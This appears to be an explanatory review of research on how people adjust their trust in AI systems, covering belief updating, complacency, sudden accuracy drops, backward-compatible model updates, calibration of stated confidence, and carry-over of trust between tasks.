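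To adjust their reliance on an AI, a person must see outcomes, revise their belief about the AI, and act on the revised belief. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues point out that this process can fail at any of these steps. Feedback may not change the belief, may change it too little, or may change it without changing reliance. Researchers who measure only reliance may not be able to tell these three failures apart.

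The data come from their three-task experiment, which had ten cases per task. In each case, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. Across 7,200 cases, 67.3% of the ratings did not change, and 76.4% changed by less than five points.

Overall, reported beliefs moved about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark, but this average doesn't describe a typical adjustment. Most reports didn't change, and those that did moved 95% as far as the benchmark on average. As Biswas and colleagues acknowledge, the 95% somewhat overstates how well people updated, because it leaves out every case in which a person should have changed their belief and didn't.

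Some reports may have stayed the same because people rounded. In the earlier example, a person who thought an AI was 80% accurate would move to 82% after a correct answer or 72% after a wrong one. Someone who reports only multiples of ten would still report 80% after the correct answer but 70% after the wrong one. This fits the finding that reports were more likely to change when the feedback was further from what the person expected.

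Rounding cannot easily explain why some people never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy over 30 cases. They started about as far from the true accuracy as everyone else and saw equally surprising feedback. By the end of a task, their estimates were still off by an average of 29.5 points, while the others had reduced their error to 21.1 points.

Responding only to surprises should do less harm after a fall in accuracy than in other situations, because someone who expects the AI to be right 90% of the time will be very surprised by every error. The experiment did not test this, because the AI's accuracy changed between tasks but not within them.

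These studies also provide little evidence on whether beliefs about an AI can change without reliance changing. Biswas and colleagues report only that beliefs changed about as often when people had used the AI's answer (30% of cases) as when they hadn't (33%). Jones and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant. Students who received no feedback rated the model that had always been right as wrong less often than the one that had always been wrong (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but on the final question they adopted the two models' answers about equally often (90% and 89% of the time). They gave the ratings after that question, so the belief may have formed too late to affect their choice.

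### Complacency after steady performance

Automation researchers studied the effects of a long, uneventful track record decades before people took advice from language models. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed low or high throughout for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

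After about 20 minutes with other work to do, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied. They could evidently recognise a failure when they looked for one, so those with the constant system seem to have looked less when they had other work.

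These results suggest that even a habit of checking, which should survive most changes in the AI, weakens when the AI performs steadily and the person is busy. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

Checking less is partly reasonable, since time spent checking an AI that is nearly always right is mostly wasted. But it delays the discovery of any later fall in accuracy, so the better an AI's record has been, the longer a decline may go unnoticed. If it takes 20 checked outcomes to reveal a drop from 90% to 70%, a person who has gone from checking one case in ten to one in a hundred will need about 2,000 cases to see that many, instead of 200.

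### A sudden fall in the middle of a session

Few experiments have changed an AI's accuracy while people were using it. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move on their own, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. After the twentieth puzzle, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

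*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reanalysed the results in 2026. In the group whose AI got worse, people made a good final move on 69.6% of puzzles 11 to 20. That share fell to 20.8% on the next five puzzles and rose to 32.8% on the last five. The moves people chose before seeing any advice showed no comparable change, so harder puzzles do not explain the fall.

An ideal observer would have noticed this change after five puzzles on average. When accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, each wrong answer multiplies the odds of a change by 4, and each correct answer divides them by 4. The odds pass 20 to 1 once there have been three more wrong answers than correct ones. By the last five puzzles, participants who saw the outcomes had enough evidence to stop relying on the AI.

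It is harder to tell from their scores whether they did stop. The reanalysis compares participants' scores with their own earlier scores, and only 8.3% of those it assessed got back to at least 90% of their previous level. But they had reached that level with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Someone who responded perfectly to the change would ignore the AI and score only what they could alone, which might be far lower. Rejecting a bad suggestion in chess also doesn't give them a good move, whereas in a yes-or-no task it gives them the right answer. Much of the measured loss may therefore come from no longer having accurate help. A fairer standard would be each person's unaided score on the same puzzles.

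The experiment also suggests why people might keep following a failing AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* found that the AI's poor performance lowered people's confidence in themselves, and that this self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Confidence in the AI made people more likely to accept a suggestion, while confidence in themselves made them less likely to. An AI's errors could therefore lower both kinds of confidence and leave a person about as likely to follow it as before.

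### When a better model makes the team worse

An update differs from other changes in accuracy because someone knows it has happened. Updates are routine. OpenAI has already deprecated GPT-4.5, the language model that students learned to trust or distrust in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. Developers usually replace a model with a more accurate one, but this may not always help.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, argue that updating an AI can make the person and the AI together perform worse, even if the AI becomes more accurate. This can happen when the update introduces errors in cases where users have learned to rely on the AI.

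Suppose a person handles 80 routine cases and 20 unusual ones. The old model is right on 76 of the routine cases but only 10 of the unusual ones. The person has learned to follow it on routine cases and to decide the unusual ones alone, getting 14 right. Two possible updates are equally accurate:

| | Routine cases right (of 80) | Unusual cases right (of 20) | AI alone | Person using the old rule | Compatibility |
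|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 76 | 10 | 86 | 90 | – |
| Update A | 72 | 19 | 91 | 86 | 95% |
| Update B | 76 | 15 | 91 | 90 | 94% |

Update A makes the AI five points more accurate but the team four points less accurate, because the person relies on the AI in the same way as before. They follow it on routine cases, where it now makes twice as many errors, and ignore it on unusual cases, where it has become very accurate.

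Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves users' expectations with a *compatibility score*. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

A score of 100% means that the update introduces no new errors. For the table, suppose that Update A gets four routine cases wrong that the old model got right, but is still right on all the other cases the old model got right, for a score of 82/86. Update B is still right on all the routine cases the old model got right, but on only five of the ten unusual ones, for a score of 81/86.

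In this example, the less compatible update is the harmless one, because the score counts every new error equally, but an error matters to this person only in cases where they follow the AI. A developer who knew each user's habits could count only the errors that would affect that user. Most developers don't know those habits, and different users rely on a model in different cases, so the plain score is a cautious substitute.

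Bansal and colleagues tested standard machine-learning methods on three high-stakes prediction problems and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, because it does not take into account which cases the previous model got right. In their experiment with people, compatible updates raised the human-AI team's performance, while incompatible updates reduced it even though the AI had improved.

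Their remedy is to penalise new errors during training. If *L*(*x*) is the usual penalty for the new model's error on case *x*, training minimises:

Σ *L*(*x*) over all cases + λ × Σ *L*(*x*) over cases the old model got right

This is equivalent to giving examples the old model got right a weight of 1 + λ and those it got wrong a weight of 1. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the new model makes fewer new errors but is less able to correct old ones, so it may be less accurate overall. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could adjust this trade-off through λ, and could sometimes make an update much more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

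The right choice depends on who uses the AI and how fast they relearn. New users have no old rule to unlearn and would do best with the most accurate model. With Update A, the experienced person in the example makes four fewer correct decisions per 100 cases until they start following the AI on unusual cases too. After that, they get 91 per 100 right, one more than before the update. If this change takes 500 cases, they will have lost 20 correct decisions and will need another 2,000 cases to make up for them.

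It could take much less time. If the AI's accuracy on unusual cases has risen from 50% to 95%, about six outcomes are enough for 20-to-1 evidence of the improvement. But the person has stopped looking at the AI's answers on those cases, so they may never see enough outcomes to notice. The developer could solve this by telling users which kinds of case the model has become better at and which it has become worse at. Announcing only that overall accuracy has risen from 86% to 91% would encourage people to rely on the model more everywhere, including on the routine cases where it has become worse.

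## Learned use of the AI's stated confidence

When an AI displays its confidence with each answer, people can use that confidence to judge how far to trust the answer, even if nobody has told them that the model or the inputs have changed. An AI's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it displays at 90% confidence are correct. (Overall calibration is a property of a person's belief, not of the AI's confidence.) Many models are poorly calibrated, so their users have to learn how often answers at each confidence level are correct.

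### Baseline and sensitivity

What users learn is a mapping from the displayed number to the chance that the answer is right. In *Learning to Trust*, it depends on the person's baseline trust in the AI, *b*, and their sensitivity to its stated confidence, *w*. If the AI displays confidence *c* and the person thinks the answer has a chance *v* of being right, then:

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

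A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, and a person with *w* = 0 ignores it.

Participants in the study started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. Someone with those values takes a displayed 90% to mean 89%, but takes 50% to mean 65% and 20% to mean 41%, so they put too much trust in answers that the AI marks as doubtful.

In the model, each result changes the baseline and the sensitivity, *w*, in proportion to the person's surprise, which is 1 − *v* after a right answer and −*v* after a wrong one. The change in *w* also depends on the log odds of the displayed number. A wrong answer at 90% therefore lowers both the baseline and the sensitivity. A wrong answer at 10% lowers the baseline but raises the sensitivity, because the low number was a good warning. A result at 50% changes only the baseline, since the log odds of 50% are zero.

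### Fifty trials with feedback

In the experiment, 200 participants each completed 50 trials. On each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's stated confidence could help participants judge its answer. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions.

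| AI's confidence | Best rule | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People became more suspicious of the overconfident AI, but they also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%, and by the end they accepted 92% of the right ones. In the fitted model, these changes correspond to a large fall in the baseline, from 0.62 to −1.9, and a rise in sensitivity to almost 3.

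By the study's criterion, 44% of participants failed to learn the reversed condition, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. Those who failed ended with a sensitivity of about zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's stated confidence but not to interpret it in reverse.

These results probably overstate how well people would learn from a real AI, because the AI's stated confidence was extremely informative. In the standard condition, more than 99% of answers shown with 70% confidence were right, and more than 99% of those shown with 30% confidence were wrong. Participants only had to find a cut-off, and the best one would have made them right 97% of the time. They also had no judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's. The experiment didn't test whether they could apply what they had learned to a new kind of input.

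### When 90% comes to mean 65%

Suppose an AI's confidence is calibrated on familiar inputs, but on new ones only 65% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A user who is right 75% of the time alone, and who has correctly learned to follow the AI when it shows 90%, now makes ten fewer correct decisions per hundred such cases than they would alone. A user who had never learned to trust the AI's stated confidence might have done better.

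The fall to 65% could come from a change in the baseline or in the sensitivity, with very different consequences at other levels of confidence:

| Displayed confidence | Right before | Right after, if only the baseline fell | Right after, if only the sensitivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 24% | 53% |
| 80% | 80% | 45% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | 65% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

If only the baseline fell, this user should follow the AI when it displays more than about 94% confidence. If only the sensitivity fell, the threshold is about 98%. The user can't tell which of the two fell from results at 90% confidence alone, however many they see, so they need feedback at several confidence levels to relearn the mapping.

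An image classifier's confidence can be a worse guide to its accuracy on new kinds of images. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a digit classifier's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was about 1.5 points on the kinds of image used for training and 16 points on a different collection of digits.

The evidence on recent language models is more mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. In one condition a model had only the documents it needed, and in the other it had to find them among many irrelevant ones. These are the results for answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more:

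| Model | Documents | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Relevant only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Relevant and irrelevant | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant and irrelevant | 98.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6-sol was much worse calibrated than Fable 5, but a given stated confidence corresponded to about the same accuracy in both conditions. A user who had learned that 98% confidence meant about 82% accuracy could have kept relying on that mapping, while a user who had rightly learned to take Fable 5's stated confidence at face value would have become slightly overconfident. For an experienced user, a constant bias does less harm than a change in the bias. However, GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, so its stated confidence was little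 help in deciding which ones to check.

With about 80 to 100 answers in each condition, Fable 5's six-point fall could be due to chance. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the exact gaps are uncertain. These data support the direction of the example, but not a fall nearly as large as 90% to 65%.

Larger changes appear in sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, measured how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, scored 0.78 on questions from the US medical licensing exam and 0.51 on specialist medical questions.

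She and her colleagues then tested five newer models on 200 questions of each kind. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 0.87 to 0.61, GLM-5.1 from 0.84 to 0.54 and MiniMax-M2.5 from 0.82 to 0.53. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, were already close to chance on the licensing questions. The higher scores are imprecise, because a model that gets 94.5% of 200 questions right leaves only 11 wrong answers to compare. The specialist questions were also much harder, so difficulty may matter more than unfamiliarity.

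Users cannot correct a loss of sensitivity the way they can correct overconfidence. Someone who knows that the AI's stated confidence is 20 points too high can subtract 20, but if right and wrong answers carry the same numbers, users cannot tell them apart by reinterpreting those numbers. She and colleagues tried several statistical corrections on the older model's specialist answers, and the best score was only 0.51.

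An AI's stated confidence can also be too low. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four kinds of question. Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the best score, was somewhat underconfident on all four. Many models gave 25% confidence on questions they could only guess at, but guessed right more often than that. A user who had learned to discount an overconfident AI could therefore discount too much after moving to a different model or kind of question.

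Developers can reduce the problem through training, though not reliably. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and had the lowest calibration error on two tests of other subjects, but a rival method did better on a third test that was less similar to the training material. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that when a separate model estimates the confidence, improvements on familiar tasks do not consistently carry over to coding and factual questions. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven calibration methods on one medical-image dataset and again on datasets from elsewhere. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, meaning that the two rankings had almost no relationship on average. A vendor's evidence that its confidence display works in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

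### Do people notice?

People who don't find out whether an AI's answers were correct mostly assume that its stated confidence is about right. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants had to say which of three US cities a photo showed. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

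In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photos without learning the answers. Afterwards, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI identified the problem. Guessing among the three options would have been right 33% of the time.

This is little evidence of how observant people are, because they had almost nothing to observe. Even with the answers, ten photos could hardly have revealed a ten-point gap, since an AI that is 80% accurate has about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten right.

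The gap still affected their decisions on the next 30 photos. Between their first and final answers, people's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 points with the underconfident one. People followed the overconfident AI too readily when it was wrong and rejected the underconfident one too readily when it was right.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI then described it correctly, but this partly tested whether they remembered what they had read.

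People who knew their AI was overconfident did not get significantly better results than the uninformed group. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 for the uninformed group. They also trusted the AI's predictions less than people with the calibrated AI did, though both AIs were right equally often. They had lowered their opinion of the AI's accuracy when they only needed to reinterpret its stated confidence.

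The wording of the warning may have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would have estimated its accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people achieved alone, and so had good reason to stop following it. But the warning about underconfidence also exaggerated the gap, and it did not make people follow the AI significantly more. People may think less of an adviser that misjudges its own accuracy in either direction.

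*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) mixed accurate and misleading confidence labels within a single session. The 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each time giving an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, which was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles where the label matched the suggestion's correctness (high on right answers, low on wrong ones), but by only 2 points where the labels were reversed.

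That contrast mainly shows that people followed the labels. A person who always accepted "high" and always rejected "low" would produce the same pattern without noticing anything. The label fitted eight of the 15 puzzles labelled high or low and misled on the other seven, so people also had no dependable link between label and accuracy to learn.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the difference, because they rated the AI as slightly more useful when its label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). This is weak evidence, because the puzzles differed between the two kinds of case and came in a fixed order, and the label itself had a much larger effect on the ratings (2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low).

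People may not notice poor calibration even when they see outcomes. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), participants saw 20 predictions about rain or loan repayments, each followed by the actual outcome. They reported similar trust whether or not the probabilities were calibrated. In the rain task, the uncalibrated model's average error was about nine points, which would be hard to detect in 20 cases.

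People's behaviour can also change without a change in the trust they report. When Nizri and colleagues made the calibrated probabilities more extreme, to offset people's tendency to discount high probabilities, decisions followed the predictions more closely but reported trust stayed the same. A designer could therefore make people follow an AI more by displaying probabilities that are no longer accurate.

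### A few confident errors

Most of these experiments used confidence that was wrong throughout. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) made it wrong for only a short period, and reliable before and after. Participants saw 60 answers to questions with invented premises, so they could not rely on their own knowledge. They used the AI's confidence to judge whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, then found out whether the answer was right.

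The AI was normally right 70% of the time and showed higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. One group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers in a row at 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. This group bet about 5 cents on average and afterwards won about 4.0 cents a question, compared with 7 cents and 5.2 cents in a group that saw no such errors. Five right answers at very low confidence lowered bets less, but winnings still fell to 4.2 cents a question.

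A further comparison varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had almost returned to normal by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not. Strictly, the bet measures people's trust in their own reading of the AI, since someone certain that an answer was wrong could also bet the full 10 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat it as a measure of trust in the AI itself. People seem to have remained doubtful about how the AI's stated confidence related to whether its answers were right.

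Some lasting doubt was reasonable. The game's design meant that a person would see about 14 normal answers at 70% confidence or more over the whole session, all of them right. With the five errors included, about 14 out of 19 were right by the end, or about 74%. A careful person who kept count would therefore stay wary of high confidence long after the AI had returned to normal. The small bets were still a poor response, because a person wins the most on average by betting the full 10 cents whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong.

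Confident errors on one type of question also lowered people's bets on a different type. In another version of the game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and confined the confident errors to one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the AI's confidence was as reliable as before. People distinguished between the types, but more than half of the loss carried over. The game helped them tell the types apart by labelling every question as trivia or mathematics, and ordinary users may lack such labels.

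## Carrying a belief about an AI from one task to another

Suppose the benefits office starts using the clerk's software to draft letters to applicants. She knows how well it reads forms but has never seen it write. She could ignore its record with forms, expect the same accuracy from its letters, or expect something in between, as the benchmark correlations suggest. In experiments, people's expectations do tend to fall in between, but it is hard to tell how much of their belief about the new task comes from the old one.

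### One AI, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues ran the most direct test, a three-task experiment in which a simulated AI was right on 30% of grammar trials, 60% of travel trials and 90% of image trials. The 240 participants did the tasks in one of six orders, so every task came first, second and third equally often. They stated their belief in the AI before each task and again after each trial.

The carry-over of 3 to 4 points for every 10 comes from two estimates. Suppose one person ends a task believing that the AI is right 85% of the time and another ends it believing that the AI is right 40% of the time, a gap of 45 points. They would start the next task about 13 points apart under the lower estimate (a slope of 0.296) and about 19 points apart under the higher one (0.432).

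Participants seem to have had little idea which tasks the AI would be good at. Among people who ended the previous task with the same belief, average starting beliefs for the three tasks were within three points of each other. The AI's 30% accuracy on the grammar task would have been hard to guess, because the task was to say whether a sentence was correct, and random answers to a yes-or-no question are right about half the time.

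Beliefs moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Regressing the actual changes in belief on the required ones gave a slope of 0.52, where 1 is the Bayesian rate, and looser rules for excluding inconsistent answers gave 0.47 to 0.49. The required changes depend on *S*, the number of past cases a belief was worth, which was estimated from people's own predictions of how one more right or wrong answer would change their minds. People therefore moved about half as far as their own predictions implied. Part of the shortfall may be an artefact, because errors in estimating *S* add noise to the required changes, which can pull the slope towards zero.

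Slow updating makes a carried-over belief last longer. Suppose the two people in the example start the new task 13 points apart, each with an *S* of 9, and see the same ten results. Ideal learners would finish about 6 points apart. People who changed their beliefs 0.52 times as much would finish about 10 points apart.

Beliefs also predicted whether people delegated to the AI, meaning they let it answer. One analysis included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and their coefficients for the log odds of delegating were 1.92 and −1.54. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, a belief 0.13 higher would raise that chance to 56%. By these coefficients, self-confidence matters nearly as much as belief, though Biswas and colleagues call belief the dominant influence.

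### General optimism or the AI's record?

The slopes of 0.3 and 0.4 come largely from comparing different people, who vary in how much they trust AI before seeing it do anything. In the same experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. People who score high on this scale will tend to end one task and start the next with a high belief, even if nothing carries over. Biswas and colleagues checked for individual differences by adding AI literacy and enjoyment of demanding thought to their model, which left the slope unchanged, but they did not include the trust scale in that check.

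An appendix to the paper reports a third estimate, which compares each person only with themselves:

| Comparison | Slope | Gap in starting belief after ending at 85% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Between all participants | 0.432 | 19 points |
| Between all participants, with an estimated baseline for each | 0.296 | 13 points |
| Between each person's own second and third tasks | 0.041 | 2 points |

The estimated slope shrinks as the analysis removes more of the stable differences between people, and the last slope is not significantly different from zero. The model behind the middle slope removes these differences only partly, because it assumes that a person's baseline is unrelated to their belief at the end of the previous task.

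However, the third estimate is probably too low. Someone who happens to start the second task unusually hopeful will tend to finish it hopeful too, so their ending belief rises from the first task to the second. But their starting belief will probably fall from the second task to the third, because it was unusually high in the second. These opposite changes produce a negative relationship that can hide real carry-over.

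The order of the tasks gives better evidence because Biswas and colleagues assigned it at random. Optimists were no more likely than pessimists to have just seen the AI do well, so general optimism cannot explain differences that depend on the previous task. For every 10 points of accuracy the AI had shown on that task, people started the next one with a belief 0.88 points higher. Having just done the image task rather than the grammar task therefore raised their starting belief by about 5 points.

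The slope this implies is uncertain. If people's beliefs at the end of those two tasks differed by 30 points, half the difference in accuracy, then 5 points implies a slope of about 0.18. But half of the observations come from third tasks, before which everyone had seen the AI do the other two tasks and only the order differed. If those observations showed no effect, the slope for second tasks alone would be about 0.35.

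Each level of accuracy was also tied to a single task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing an AI fail from the effect of seeing it fail at grammar, which people might take as an especially bad sign. Giving some participants an AI that was good at grammar and bad at images would settle this. Biswas and colleagues decided against varying accuracy in this way because they wanted to follow each person through all three levels, but they could have done both by changing which task had which level from person to person.

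People therefore carry over some of their belief about the AI, but the experiment doesn't establish how much. It also doesn't show that they carry over too much, because people shouldn't be expected to discard everything they learned on earlier tasks when the same model does every task.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Carry-over should be greater between tasks that have more in common. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 32 people in two settings. One used a real household robot that picked up objects or navigated a room, and the other used a simulated self-driving car that parked or handled junctions and merging traffic. Participants rated how much they trusted the machine to succeed at three tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and then rated their trust again.

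After people watched the household robot attempt a task, their trust in it for that task and for another of the same kind and difficulty differed by only 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. For a different kind of task, the difference was 1.78 points. Watching the robot also changed people's trust more for the same kind of task than for a different kind. Among people who saw it succeed, trust carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones.

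Soh and colleagues report that trust also changed significantly for the other kind of task, but random drift in the ratings could account for some of that change. They measure change as an absolute difference, so a rise from 4 to 5 and a fall from 5 to 4 both count as 1, and random drift would produce an average above zero. Drift is less of a problem for the comparison between the two kinds of task, because it should affect both.

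Soh and colleagues also built a model in which a person has a separate level of trust for each task. It treats tasks as points in a space and calculates the similarity of two tasks from the distance *d* between them:

*k* = exp(−*d*²)

When a person first sees the machine succeed or fail at one task, the model adjusts its underlying score for that task and moves the other task's score by *k* times as much. All of the change carries over between tasks at the same point, 37% between tasks one unit apart, and about 2% between tasks two units apart. A slope of 0.3, like the middle estimate from Biswas and colleagues, would correspond to a distance of about 1.1. The model calculated the distances from short verbal descriptions of the tasks. On tasks it had not been fitted to, it predicted people's trust better than earlier models that treated trust in a machine as a single number.

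People may also trust an AI less on some tasks for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages for a user. Trust was lowest for emailing a professor, at 3.1 out of 5, and the students wanted the agent to ask for approval there more than on any other task. The researchers attribute this to the email being both irreversible and visible to someone else. A task with higher stakes, checking that an assignment was ready to submit, did not get the same response. The clerk might read every letter before it goes out because she can't take it back, even if she believes the software is accurate.

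Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust for each task rather than for the agent as a whole, but trust could differ between tasks and still carry over from one to another. Seeing the agent find the right file might raise a student's trust in it with email, even if the student always trusts it less with email than with files. To detect that, the researchers would have had to vary how well the agent did the earlier task.

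### When people have already seen the AI do the task

The software's record with forms should matter less to the clerk once she has read 30 of its letters. Researchers test for this kind of influence between tasks using *choice independence*, a principle from decision theory. Under this principle, a person's choice between doing a task and delegating it to an AI should not depend on how well the AI does an unrelated task.

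Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 people predict how much water two invented crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants learned that wind mattered most and that they could ignore temperature. For the hard crop, they had to work out the rule themselves. Participants first saw 20 past cases with the AI's predictions and errors for both crops, then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In ten paid rounds without feedback, they chose for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's.

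For some groups, the AI made the best possible prediction for both crops. For others, the researchers added errors to its predictions for only one crop. These errors were either large and present about half the time, or moderate and present every time. The table shows how often people delegated predictions to the AI for the crop without added errors.

| Crop delegated | Errors added on the other crop | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
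|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Large, half the time | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Moderate, every time | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Large, half the time | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Moderate, every time | 71% | 82% |

On the easy crop, people delegated 11 points less often when the AI was bad at the hard one. On the hard crop, the first difference was not significant and the second was reversed, with people delegating more when the AI was bad at the easy crop. Erlei and colleagues had not expected this increase. A general impression of the AI as good or bad would explain the results for the easy crop but not the increase on the hard one. A contrast effect, in which an AI looks better at one task because it is worse at another, would explain the increase, but it also predicts more delegation on the easy crop, where people delegated less.

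This experiment is a stronger test than the one with three tasks for two reasons. The researchers randomly varied the AI's performance on one task and kept it the same on the other, so neither general optimism nor the nature of the task can explain the differences. Participants had also seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the crop in question, so they should have had little to learn from the AI's performance on the other crop.

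Even so, taking the other crop into account may have been rational. Choice independence requires that performance on one task carries no information about the other, and the two tasks here were very similar, because the same AI predicted the same kind of quantity from the same three measurements. Someone who saw it make large errors on one crop might reasonably worry that it would start making them on the other, especially as the paid rounds gave no feedback that would reveal this. The participants also didn't lose much. In the first row of the table, people's own predictions for the easy crop were about 6 units worse than the AI's on average, and each unit cost one coin out of a possible 35, so delegating 11 percentage points less often cost roughly 0.6 of a coin per prediction.

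The second row of the table suggests that reliance can carry over even when beliefs about accuracy do not. Moderate, constant errors on the hard crop did not significantly change people's estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop, but people still delegated the easy crop less often and rated the AI as less trustworthy overall. Measuring only beliefs about the new task would have missed this effect.

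In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) looked for the same pattern in a smaller experiment with a real language model. They paid 32 bilingual writers to produce charity advertisements in English and Spanish, with help from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that scored lower in Spanish on tests of following instructions. During the English task, the 16 writers who had started in English asked the model to draft text 28 times, while the 16 who had already used it in Spanish asked 10 times. The researchers infer that a worse experience in Spanish made people less willing to use the model in English.

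The writers who started in English also used the drafting feature more in Spanish. These were the same 16 people, so one group may have liked the feature more than the other. Twenty-eight requests is fewer than two per writer, so a few keen users could have produced much of the difference. The result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but with groups this small it only weakly supports carry-over. Language order made no difference to how much money the advertisements raised when other participants read them.

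### When the person can check only part of the work

The farming experiment gave people feedback on both tasks during practice. Often, though, a person can check an AI's work on one kind of case but not on another. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, set up this situation with 300 people. Half saw an AI name shapes, some ordinary and some invented for the study, such as a "Pyrangle". The other half saw it name common and obscure animals. All participants had to say whether each answer was right, and they never received feedback.

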